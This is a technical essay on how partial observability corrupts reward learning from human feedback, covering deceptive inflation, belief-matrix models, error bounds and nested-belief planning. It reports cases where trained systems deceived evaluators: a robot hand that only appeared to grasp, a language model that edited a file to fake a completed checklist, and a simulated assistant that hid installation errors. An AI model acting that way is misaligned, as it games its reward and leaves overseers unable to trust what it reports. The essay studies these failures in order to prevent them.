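A person who understands how the world works can still be wrong about what happened because she saw only part of it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an example from training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short videos and chose the better one in each pair. The robot learned from their choices to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The evaluators knew what they wanted and answered honestly, but they thought they saw a grasp, and the training method treated their answers as approval of what the robot had actually done.

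Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices, usually by assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational, and then trains the robot to maximize that reward. In the same project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the evaluator less than an hour. AI companies also use RLHF to train chatbots, with text in place of videos.

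OpenAI fixed the hovering hand by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Such a repair is possible only after someone notices the problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists later cases in which evaluators misjudged more than depth. In one, a language model changed a file so that a simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. In another, language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check the models' answers and code.

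### Why training rewards looking good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. Let s be a complete history of what happened and G(s) its return, which is the total discounted reward. The evaluator doesn't see s. She sees an observation o, such as a video, and then gives each possible history a probability B(s | o). Her estimate of the return is

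(BG)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

She chooses between two observations by the Boltzmann rule, using these estimates as the values. B can be any set of probabilities, so she needn't be a good reasoner.

Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw the actual history s. It therefore treats her estimate of how good the history was as an estimate for s, and with enough comparisons it learns how good each history looks to her rather than how good it is.

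Suppose a grasp is worth 1 to the human and hovering is worth 0. After watching an unclear video of the robot's hand hovering, she thinks a grasp is 80% likely and gives the video a score of 0.8. (This example uses scores to keep the arithmetic simple. Comparisons reveal the same information, except for a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.) The robot can't grasp yet, but it can push the ball into a tray, which is worth 0.5 and which she would see clearly. If the robot assumes she saw what really happened, it concludes that hovering is worth 0.8. It then hovers instead of pushing the ball, so she loses 0.5, and further feedback only makes it more confident in its conclusion.

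The problem remains when the robot learns to grasp. The human also gives 0.8 to a real grasp filmed from the same angle, so the robot has no reason to prefer grasping to hovering. If turning towards the camera lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1 but lets her see the grasp clearly, she scores the result 0.9. The robot therefore turns, although grasping without turning is worth more.

Lang and colleagues call the first mistake deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, a policy that makes this mistake scores higher and leads the human to overestimate the return by more on average. The second mistake is overjustification, in which the robot reduces the human's underestimates at the expense of real reward. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

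They prove that whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy commits at least one of these mistakes, provided that the same history always produces the same observation. Let J be a policy's real value, J_obs its average score, E⁺ her average overestimate and E⁻ her average underestimate. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, so its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both.

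The same equation limits the harm. The value loss is at most the increase in E⁺ − E⁻, a bound given in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the example, E⁺ − E⁻ rises from 0 for the tray to 0.8 for hovering, and the loss is 0.5. The loss would nearly reach this limit if the tray were worth just under 0.8, because the two options would then look almost equally good to her.

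An evaluator who knew the robot's policy and reasoned perfectly would cause no such problem, because her estimates would be right on average. If she knew that this robot only hovers, she wouldn't take an unclear video as evidence of a grasp. The actual evaluator's 80% estimate may have been accurate early in training, if four out of five such videos then showed real grasps, but it becomes too high as training makes hovering more common.

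### Crediting feedback to what she believed

A robot can avoid the mistake by modelling what the evaluator thinks she saw. Suppose it already knows that hovering is worth nothing, and it estimates that she gives a grasp probability p̂. It then infers that a grasp is worth 0.8/p̂, which equals the correct value of 1 if p̂ is 0.8.

If p̂ is 0.4, the robot infers that a grasp is worth 2. If it later chooses between a real grasp and an option worth 1.2, it picks the grasp and the human loses 0.2. With these options, any p̂ above 2/3 would have led to the right choice. With other options, a smaller error could also lead to the wrong choice, but the loss from choosing between a grasp and an option of known value can't exceed the error in the grasp's inferred value, |0.8/p̂ − 1|.

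Underestimating how sure she was is riskier than overestimating it. If the robot overestimates, the loss is at most 0.2, because p̂ is at most 1 and a grasp therefore seems to be worth at least 0.8. The loss from an underestimate has no upper limit. For example, at p̂ = 0.1 a grasp seems to be worth 8, and the robot would choose it over something worth 7.

Each of these robots knows that hovering is worthless, so none of them hovers, no matter how wrong its p̂ is. A robot that has to learn this from the human's feedback may be unable to, even if its p̂ is exactly right.

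### What a correct belief matrix leaves open

If g is the value of a grasp and h the value of hovering, her score for the unclear video gives the robot one equation, 0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8. The true values, g = 1 and h = 0, satisfy it, but so do g = 0.75 and h = 1, which would make hovering better than grasping. Showing her the same video again doesn't help the robot rule out the wrong values, because it only produces the same equation.

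Lang and colleagues write all her beliefs as a belief matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. If a change to the returns, G′, satisfies BG′ = 0, it leaves all her estimates the same. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the kernel of B. Not every change is possible, though, because a return is a discounted sum of the rewards for individual states. If Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns, G′ must also be in the image of Γ, the set of returns that some reward function could produce. The ambiguity that remains is therefore

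ker B ∩ im Γ

Lang and colleagues study a human who compares a robot's behaviors after seeing only part of what happened. They prove that a return function fits all her comparisons exactly when it equals the true return function plus a constant and an error her feedback can't reveal. These errors are the return functions, each produced by some reward function, whose expected value under her beliefs is zero whatever she observes. If the only such error is zero, her feedback determines the best policy.

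When each history fully determines what the human observes, and two histories produce the same observation, B has fewer rows than columns, so there must be some changes to the returns that the human cannot detect. The robot can then recover the true returns only if the way rewards add up to returns, or some other knowledge, rules those changes out.

This was tested on a simulated assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads its log. In one task, the assistant can install the CUDA package, with or without hiding error messages, or skip it. In the other, it can install the NumPy package, with a normal log or a long one that the evaluator dislikes, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator suspects to some degree that the assistant has hidden a failure. If it doesn't mention NumPy, she thinks the installation may have succeeded.

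| Package | Chance that installation works | Her belief after a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the correct B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | installs with errors visible | skips it (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% success | skips it | installs with normal log (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% success | installs with long log | installs with normal log (best) |

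Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and using the correct belief matrix fixed three of them. It didn't fix the first because a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the human whether or not the assistant hid errors. Her feedback determines only an average of the values of these two outcomes, so it is also consistent with a very high value for success with hidden errors. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. For NumPy, the way returns add up removes the ambiguity.

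Four small cases with a simulated evaluator are a proof of concept, and the robot's belief matrix in them had no errors. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. So even a robot that knows the human's beliefs perfectly needs a safe way to choose among the return functions that fit the feedback.

### How small errors in the belief matrix grow

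Lang and colleagues also prove a bound for a robot whose belief matrix is slightly wrong. It assumes that the ambiguity is zero. The robot uses B + Δ instead of B, and the size of the error, ‖Δ‖, is at most ρ. (The size of a matrix here is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) The robot infers the returns G̃ that come closest to reproducing her estimates. For every policy, its idea of the policy's value is then wrong by at most

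ρ‖G‖ × XY(12XY² + 1)

Y is the size of B and X is the size of (BᵀB)⁻¹, both restricted to returns that some reward function could produce. X is large when B nearly hides some difference between returns. The bound holds only if ρ ≤ Y and ρ² + 2Yρ ≤ 1/(2X). For a square matrix with an inverse it simplifies to

2ρ‖B‖‖G‖‖B⁻¹‖², provided that ρ ≤ 1/(2‖B⁻¹‖)

As with the bound from prediction error, the limit on value loss is twice as large.

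Two nearly identical videos show why B⁻¹ matters so much. After the first, the evaluator thinks a grasp is 80% likely, and after the second 78%, so she scores them 0.80 and 0.78. The robot knows her belief about the first video but estimates the second as p̂₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(0.80 − p̂₂)(g − h) = 0.02

The table shows what the robot infers, and what she loses when it then chooses between hovering and the tray worth 0.5.

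| p̂₂ | Inferred value of a grasp | Inferred value of hovering | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 1.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.5 |

An error of 0.03 is enough to reverse the preference the robot infers. At p̂₂ = 0.81, the robot thinks the second video made her slightly more confident of a grasp. She gave it a slightly lower score, so the robot concludes that she would rather the hand hovered. If the two videos had been more alike, a smaller error would have had the same effect.

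Now suppose the second video is clear enough that she gives a grasp only a 5% chance. If the robot estimates this as 8%, the error is again 0.03, but neither inferred value is wrong by more than 0.04. A designer who can choose the videos should therefore include some that lead her to very different beliefs.

The published bound reflects this contrast but greatly overstates the error. For the nearly identical videos, ‖B⁻¹‖ is about 58, and the bound applies only if p̂₂ is within about 0.006 of the truth. At that distance, the bound on the error in a policy's value is about 65, while the largest real error is 0.34. A tighter bound follows from how the robot chooses G̃, which satisfies (B + Δ)G̃ = BG. Subtracting (B + Δ)G from both sides gives (B + Δ)(G̃ − G) = −ΔG. Under the same condition on ρ, the error is then at most 2ρ‖B⁻¹‖‖G‖, which is about 1 at the same distance.

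Both versions depend on ‖G‖, which combines the returns of all possible histories, so they weaken as tasks get longer. With 1,024 possible histories, each with a return of 1, ‖G‖ is 32.

Similar observations also magnify sampling error. If the evaluator compares the two videos and β is 1, she picks the first video 50.5% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, the typical random error in this percentage is still half a percentage point, as large as the difference from 50% that the robot is trying to detect.

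Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a robot that learns a reward from preference comparisons while estimating hidden states with a slightly wrong model. Part of their bound on the reward error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the part due to the wrong model doesn't. The beliefs in their analysis are the robot's own, but the same mathematics could describe the robot's simulation of an evaluator's beliefs if the evaluator knew the true model and updated by Bayes' rule.

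Errors in those beliefs could build up over time, and Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how much the hidden state forgets its past at each step, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1. Whether the hand grasped the ball a minute ago is a fact that never changes, so if the hidden state includes it, κ_P is 0 and the condition fails. The theorem therefore does not cover lasting beliefs about past events.

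### Features instead of whole histories

Lang and Forré describe the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, which are the properties of a history that the evaluator cares about, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. People don't form probabilities over complete histories. A task with 16 states and ten steps could have about a trillion histories, and the belief matrix would need a column for each.

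Their human belief model has four parts:

- a set of features;
- an ontology, which gives the true strength λ_f(s) of each feature f in each history s;
- feature beliefs, which give the strength e_f(o) that she thinks each feature has after she sees o;
- the set of reward weights R_f that the robot considers possible.

The true return and her score are then

G(s) = Σ_f λ_f(s) R_f and score(o) = Σ_f e_f(o) R_f

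Because the weights are the same in both formulas, the robot can learn them from what the human believes happened and apply them to what really happened.

Lang and Forré call a model complete if all possible weights that reproduce the human evaluator's scores give the same returns. One way to ensure this is to show her observations varied enough that the true features of every history are a weighted sum of feature beliefs she has had.

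One of their examples is an evaluator who scores computer code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose validity is worth 2 to her and a security hole is worth −5. She scores one valid sample 2 because she misses its security hole. If she never notices a hole in any other sample either, her scores fit a positive weight on holes as well as a negative one, so even a robot that knows what she missed can't tell how she feels about holes. A robot that assumes she sees everything infers that holes don't matter to her.

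Adding one sample in which the evaluator does notice a hole makes the model complete. She scores it −3, so the robot with the correct belief model infers the right weight of −5. The robot that assumes she sees everything now has two samples with the same features but scores of 2 and −3, so it fits their average and infers a weight of −2.5. A robot can thus infer the right weights even when the evaluator makes mistakes, as long as its belief model accounts for them and she sometimes notices each kind of problem.

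### Replacing the exact model with one that covers it

A designer is unlikely to know every feature that an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model can replace the true one. One model covers another if, for every set of weights allowed in the second, the first has weights that produce the same returns for all histories and the same scores for all observations. The covering model may use completely different features.

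They prove that if a covering model is also complete, any weights in it that reproduce the evaluator's scores give the true returns, so the robot doesn't need the true belief model. But a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so making it richer can add ambiguity.

Their example is a small version of the robot hand. A hand and a button each occupy a square in a two-by-two grid, and the hand earns a reward for pressing when it is over the button. The evaluator looks at the grid edge-on, so she can tell left from right but not up from down. She cares only whether the hand and button are in the same square, neighbouring squares or opposite corners.

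The robot's model distinguishes all 16 arrangements, but the robot assumes that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change the reward. This model covers hers and is complete, so the robot learns the right returns. Without the symmetry assumption, the model would still cover hers but would no longer be complete. The robot could then assign a press a bonus of 1 in one arrangement and a penalty of 1 in its mirror image. The two arrangements look identical to her, so the robot could never detect the mistake from her scores.

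The guarantee requires exact covering. Lang and Forré leave approximate covering to future work, so their theorem doesn't bound the loss from a model that narrowly fails to cover the true one. No useful bound can depend only on the size of the shortfall, because in the example of the nearly identical videos, the robot with p̂₂ = 0.81 fails to cover her beliefs by just 0.03 and gets her preference backwards. A bound would also have to account for how much her beliefs differ after different observations, as the bound for the belief matrix does through B⁻¹.

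Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, the large networks behind systems such as chatbots. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Give a capable foundation model the full history, and use its internal activations as the true features.
2. Give a version of the model only what the evaluator saw, and use its activations as her feature beliefs.
3. Find weights that predict her scores from the activations in step 2, then apply those weights to the activations in step 1.

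Covering would follow if some linear map turned the activations into her features in both cases. The proof requires only that the map exists, not that anyone finds it. Research on sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into features that people can interpret, makes such a map plausible for the true features.

The second step is the most speculative, because the model must overlook the same things as the evaluator. If she lacks information but not skill, the designer can hide the same information from the model. If the model is more skilled than she is, Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using a less capable earlier version. But a prompt may change the model's answers without changing its internal activations. A network prompted to answer as if it had not detected a security hole may still represent the hole internally,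 and the robot would then wrongly conclude that the evaluator had noticed the hole and approved of it.

Lang and Forré call the foundation-model proposal preliminary and report no experiments on it. In November 2026, Li and colleagues objected to earlier ways of modelling an evaluator's beliefs because designers have to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't extend to open-ended tasks. The proposal is meant to avoid specifying beliefs by hand, but researchers still need to test it with evaluators whose beliefs they know, starting with simulated ones.

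### Experiments on evaluators' beliefs

Human evaluators' beliefs affect their feedback and can change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) primed people to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities and found a statistically significant change in which behaviour they preferred. An accurate model of an evaluator's beliefs could therefore become wrong after the evaluator reads something new about the agent. In the paper's synthetic experiments, the trained agent usually performed best when the evaluator's beliefs were close to a theoretical ideal.

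Researchers can also measure false beliefs directly when they know the truth. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes "belief misalignment" and a count of false statements among its measures of deception in conversations. Measuring beliefs helps because a speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false, much as the robot hand misled people by its position.

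Another approach is to correct the evaluator's beliefs before she gives feedback. In *RLHS* (2025), a model of the world simulates what a person would probably do after receiving an AI system's answer and what would happen to her as a result. The evaluator sees this outcome before judging the answer. For the robot hand, she might see the arm rise while the ball stays on the table. If the simulation is accurate, this removes the reward for merely looking good. If it wrongly shows the ball rising, she will approve of hovering with even more confidence.

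Replacing the human evaluator with an AI system doesn't remove the problem either. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tested models that watch videos of robots and judge their progress. In one video, a robot tries to water something and fails. Six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, rated the robot's progress at least as high after the failure as before it, and only three lowered their rating. A robot trained on those six models' ratings could learn to only appear to water things, just as the simulated hand learned to only appear to grasp.

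## Errors about what the human thinks the robot knows

If a person thinks the robot helping her already understands what she wants, she stops showing it her preferences. She then behaves like someone who has nothing to add, and the robot may take her silence for agreement.

Suppose the robot makes the woman one drink each morning, and she is equally likely to want coffee or tea. If she wants coffee and thinks the robot doesn't know, she puts out her coffee cup 90% of the time. If she wants tea, she leaves the counter bare. But with probability r she thinks the robot already knows her choice, perhaps because she mentioned it the night before while the robot was switched off. She then leaves the counter bare whatever she wants. The probability of a bare counter is therefore 1 if she wants tea and 0.1 + 0.9r if she wants coffee.

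If r is 0.8, the counter is bare on 91% of mornings, and on those mornings she wants tea only 55% of the time. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and asking first 0.7, so the robot should ask. A robot that assumes she always knows how little it knows (r̂ = 0) gives tea a probability of 91% when the counter is bare. It therefore makes tea, which is worth 0.15 less on average than asking. It would ask if r̂ were above 0.37.

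This kind of false belief often corrects itself, because the robot's actions reveal what it believes. When the robot hands her tea, she learns that it didn't know, and the next morning she can put out the cup. This correction helps only if she sees what the robot does and the first mistake does little harm.

### When both players can compute the robot's belief

Fisac and colleagues point out that hidden information generally creates an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. The robot has a belief about the human's goal, the human has a belief about the robot's belief, the robot has a belief about that belief, and so on. Assistance games stop the hierarchy at the first step by assuming that the human can compute the robot's belief and so can't be wrong about it. To compute it, she has to know the rule the robot uses to update it.

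Following the robot's learning demands a lot of the human, because she has to know the robot's model of her. As Lazarski and Fisac note, how the robot's belief changes depends on the whole policy it attributes to her, because an action is evidence of what she wants only when compared with what she would have done if she had wanted something else. In the faster algorithm of Malik and colleagues, she also has to know how the robot plans to respond to everything she might do, because the algorithm uses that plan to compute the values of her actions.

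A person's false belief about the world can also give her a false belief about the robot. In the two-cupboard kitchen, a woman who has the cupboards mixed up walks left to get coffee. If she thinks the robot shares her belief about the cupboards, she expects it to assign a probability of 0.9 to her wanting coffee. A robot that assumes she is right about the cupboards assigns 0.1. She thinks she has made her goal clear, so she gives the robot no further information.

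In one of Fisac and colleagues' simulated examples, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. The robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and correctly concludes that she wants soup. This inference depends on her knowing what the robot believes. A person who wanted salad and thought the robot already knew that might also wait, leaving the robot to chop the spinach.

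The players can also disagree about what a signal means. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The robot could take each button to mean the object of the same colour or the other colour, and either convention works if both players use it. If they use different conventions, the robot brings the wrong object every time, even though both know the prior and see every press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a real robot would have to deal with coordination problems, which they assume away by considering the optimal pair of policies.

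In some games, the human's estimate of the robot's belief hardly matters. Lazarski and Fisac return to their block-building task with a robot that expects the human to choose moves that teach it what she wants, which people may or may not do. Each correct block is now worth 1 and each wrong one −1. The human in this model predicts the reactions of a simpler robot that takes her moves at face value, so she is mistaken about the robot she is working with. Even so, her better move is always a block on top if she wants an L and a block at the side if she wants the other shape, whatever she thinks the robot's prior is.

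A wrong estimate changes only how strongly she prefers the right move. Suppose she wants an L, her β is 5, and she imagines a robot with a β of 1. She puts the block on top 73% of the time if she thinks the robot gives the other shape a probability of 10%, and 99.8% of the time if she thinks it gives 60%. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a perfectly reliable human can make her goal clear in one move, whatever the robot's prior, in games where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

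### Giving the human an estimate instead

In Li and colleagues' work on belief-driven value alignment, the human has only her estimate of the robot's belief, b_H(b_R), which lists the probability she thinks the robot gives to each possible preference. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with this estimate in place of the robot's real belief:

π_H(a_H | s, b_H(b_R), a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b_H(b_R), a_H, a_R; θ))

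The robot's action a_R appears in the rule because she sees it before she chooses her own.

She infers the robot's belief from what it does. Li and colleagues model this with a particle filter, a method that represents uncertainty by a large set of guesses, called particles. Here each of 100 particles is one belief the robot might have. At every step, the filter does three things:

1. It updates each particle as the robot would have updated that belief after the latest actions.
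2. It weights each particle by the probability that a robot with that belief would have acted as the robot just did.
3. It draws a new set of 100 particles in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.

Li and colleagues' robot always takes the action it thinks best, so if it reaches for the coffee, the human can rule out every particle that gives coffee less than a 50% chance. She still can't tell whether the robot is 51% sure or 99% sure, although a robot that is 51% sure may still need her help. A longer task gives her more clues, but each one shows only which side of some threshold the robot's belief is on.

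(As published, the last formula in this procedure multiplies her estimate for every preference by the same number, which changes nothing once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The program presumably uses the particles more directly, for example by averaging them.)

The robot has a similar problem, because it needs b_H(b_R) to interpret her actions and can't see it. Li and colleagues put the robot's own belief in its place, both when the robot chooses an action and when it learns from hers:

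b_R′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) × b_R(θ)

They justify this by assuming that the two beliefs will eventually converge. But the robot has to learn while they still differ. In the coffee-cup example, the substitution sets r̂ to 0, because an unsure robot assumes the human knows it is unsure. The justification is also circular, because whether the beliefs converge depends on what the robot learns from the substituted rule. Li and colleagues don't make the corresponding substitution on the human's side, because they expect biased estimates on both sides to make convergence very difficult.

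With the substitution, the robot updates its belief just as it does in Fisac and colleagues' model, where the human knows b_R. Only the simulated human behaves differently, because it now tracks the robot with a particle filter. Designers can choose how the robot reasons but not how its users reason.

### Agreement about the robot's belief

Li and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks. In one, the human and robot pick ingredients for a dish that only she knows. In the other, they move around a grid where the rewards depend on her preferences. With β at 1, the robot came closer to her true preference than under three other methods, and in the larger cooking tasks, with 8 and 10 recipes, it also earned the most reward. One of the other methods allowed for human error but ignored her estimate of the robot's belief. How the simulated human chose actions also depended on the method,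 so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the robot's better inference.

Another test in the cooking task varied β. The robot initially assigned equal probability to every preference, and the human started with a random estimate of the robot's belief.

| Human's β | Steps until her estimate agreed with the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 80 |
| 5 | about 140 |
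| 1 | about 260 |
| 0.5 | no agreement in 500 steps |

At β = 0.5, the human's actions were so random that the robot learned little from them, and its erratic behaviour then revealed little to her about what it believed.

The human and the robot can agree about what the robot knows even if the robot hasn't learned what the human wants. For example, they agree perfectly if the robot has learned nothing and the human knows that. Li and colleagues therefore also require the human to keep taking actions that are more likely under her true preference than under any other, so that the evidence for it grows without limit. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes earlier work by Yuan and colleagues that also measured separately how well the human's estimate matched the robot's values and how well the robot's values matched the true ones.

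In the simulations, the human with β = 10 reached agreement sooner, but the robot ended up with more belief in the true preference when β was 5. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people are worse at choosing actions that teach. Fisac and colleagues found the opposite in their kitchen task, where the success rate kept rising with β and reached 100% for a perfectly rational human. The human in that task knows the robot's belief, so perhaps a high β is harmful only when the human acts on a wrong estimate of that belief. Chance could also explain Li and colleagues' results, which are averages over ten runs.

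All the humans in these experiments were simulated, and Li and colleagues prove no bound on the reward lost when b_H(b_R) is wrong. The general bound based on prediction error doesn't apply here because it requires a fixed human policy. The simulated human uses the robot's policy to weight her particles, so she would respond differently to another robot even after the same history.

### Interactive POMDPs

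To avoid Li and colleagues' substitution, a robot has to keep its own estimate of what she thinks it believes. The usual framework for this is the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem for one agent that can't see the whole state of the world. An interactive POMDP adds a model of another agent, including that agent's beliefs and goals, to the hidden state. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, distinguish levels of belief:

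- A level 0 belief is about the world alone, and treats the other agent's actions as noise.
- A level 1 belief is about the world and the other agent's level 0 belief.
- A level 2 belief is about the world and the other agent's level 1 belief.

If the robot's belief about the human's preference is at level 0, her belief about that belief is at level 1, and the robot needs level 2 to represent her belief. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) numbers the levels the same way for a robot that moves so that an onlooker can tell where it is going. The onlooker uses a first-order theory of mind to guess the robot's goal, and the robot uses a second-order one to predict that guess.

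After each step, an agent predicts what the other did, what the other may have observed, and how that changed the other's belief. In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's main example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize's door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose two agents start with no idea where the tiger is, both listen, and the first hears a growl on the left. It now thinks there is an 85% chance that the tiger is on the left, a 74.5% chance that the other agent also heard a growl on the left and so has the same belief about the tiger, and a 25.5% chance that the other heard one on the right.

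Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz represent such beliefs with N particles and prove a bound for one level of nesting. Let D be the difference between the largest and smallest rewards for one step, and t the number of steps in the plan. The error in the value the agent calculates is at most

(1 − δ) × 2e(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ) + δ × D(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ)²

where e = D/(1 − γ) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

Here e is a margin for sampling error, and δ is the maximum probability of exceeding it. Using four times as many particles halves e. The bound assumes that an agent has the right model of the other agent, so it covers errors from using too few particles to represent that model exactly, but not errors from a wrong model.

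In the tiger game with two steps, the largest loss they observed was 5.61 with 100 particles and zero with 1,000. The bounds were 64.73 and 41.53, compared with a largest possible loss of 209. (They used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for which the second term of the formula alone equals 209, so the published figures must rest on a narrower range of values.)

This bound covers one level fewer than the robot needs. At deeper levels, the agent also has to approximate the beliefs it uses to predict the other agent's actions. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz doubt that a useful bound can be derived there, because a slight error about a belief can change the predicted action from the best one to the worst. They think a bound might be no tighter than the difference between the best and worst possible behaviour.

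The tiger game has such a threshold. For an agent that looks one step ahead, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if the tiger is on the left with probability above 0.9, so a change in belief from 0.89 to 0.91 is enough to make the agent open the door instead of listening. Opening a door moves the tiger to a random side, so wrongly predicting whether the agent will open one can make earlier evidence about the tiger's location worthless.

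Suppose the first agent hears two growls on the left and is certain that the other agent only listened. It puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.97 and expects to gain 6.7 by opening the right-hand door. If the other agent opened a door just before the second growl, only that growl counts, the true probability is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 on average. The first agent would probably have heard the other door creak, but its certainty would lead it to dismiss the creak as a false alarm.

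Deeper nesting also takes much more computing time. On Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's computer, one update in the tiger game with 1,000 particles took a third of a second at level 1 and nearly 12 minutes at level 2. They suggest using fewer particles for deeper beliefs, which they say are less likely to affect the best policy.

Hoang and Low give a bound that holds for any depth of reasoning, but it takes the error in the predicted actions as given, so it doesn't show how large an error about beliefs can be before a prediction changes. They also reduce the computation that deep reasoning needs by predicting the other agent as if it saw everything and believed that everyone else did too, which rules out false beliefs about what the robot knows.

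### A learner that responds to its teacher's false beliefs

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested a second-order model with people. Each participant taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards varied in colour, fill, number and shape. A rule might put red cards in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. After each card, the learner made a statement about what it believed, and the participant could try to end the session when she thought the learner knew the rule. If she was wrong, the session continued.

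The learner allowed for two biases that can make a teacher misjudge what the learner knows. One leads her to keep showing cards that look typical of the rule, such as red and blue ones, and neglect cards that would eliminate other rules. The other leads her to expect feedback about the rule she has in mind. The learner used an interactive POMDP to track what she probably thought it believed, but it didn't solve the planning problem, which takes the most computation.

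The learner normally made one statement about something it was unsure of. When its model of the teacher suggested that she was wrong about what it knew, it added a second statement, naming what she seemed to be teaching and a possibility she hadn't yet ruled out. In simulations with a biased teacher, the learner gave the correct model of the teacher a probability of 0.99, though it had been built to consider that model.

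Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after excluding three who had not understood the task and two because of a software fault. Each participant taught the second-order learner and two learners that didn't model the teacher's beliefs, in varying order. The "matched" learner made two statements about its own uncertainty whenever the second-order model would have made two, and the "random" learner did so at random times. A card's informativeness is the information it gave the learner as a share of what the best available card would have given.

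| Measure | Result for the second-order learner |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of cards after one statement | Higher than random (p < 0.0006); the matched learner also beat random (p < 0.025) |
| Informativeness of cards after two statements | Higher than matched (p < 0.0025) and random (p < 0.003) |
| Cards placed before successfully ending | Marginal overall (p < 0.082); fewer than matched (p < 0.044) |
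| Attempts to end the session | Marginal overall (p < 0.100); marginally fewer than matched (p < 0.065) |
| Cards placed after the learner knew the rule | No significant difference |
| Time per card and length of session | No significant difference |
| Rated usefulness of feedback | 3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others (p < 0.005) |
| Rated relevance of feedback | No significant difference |
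| Teachers' confidence (four ratings) | No significant difference |
| Pleasantness and ease of teaching | No significant difference |

The comparison after one statement isolates the effect of timing, because all three learners then gave the same kind of feedback. The comparison after two statements also tests the content of the feedback. For that comparison, Callaghan and colleagues left out the random learner's earliest steps, when many informative cards were still available.

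With about 15 comparisons, chance could easily produce a marginal result or two, but the differences in informativeness and usefulness are too strong for chance to be a good explanation. The evidence that the learner corrected false beliefs is weaker. Teachers' ratings of how well they understood what the learner knew averaged 2.90, compared with 2.45 for the matched learner and 2.66 for the random one, and the difference was not significant. People may have chosen better cards because they learned from the second statement what was still ambiguous, whether or not they had previously misjudged the learner. Many participants said they couldn't tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach.

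The number of attempts to end the session is the measure that most closely reflects the problem of stopping teaching too soon, and the effect on it was only marginal. Stopping too soon also did little harm in this task, because the teacher could see from a failed attempt that the learner didn't yet know the rule, and she could continue teaching. A household robot that has misunderstood a person without detecting the error may act before she gets any such warning.

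## Which mistaken assumption about the human is safer

A designer often cannot tell whether a robot's users will try to teach it. Some will and others won't, so any fixed assumption will be wrong about somebody, and it matters which mistake does less harm.

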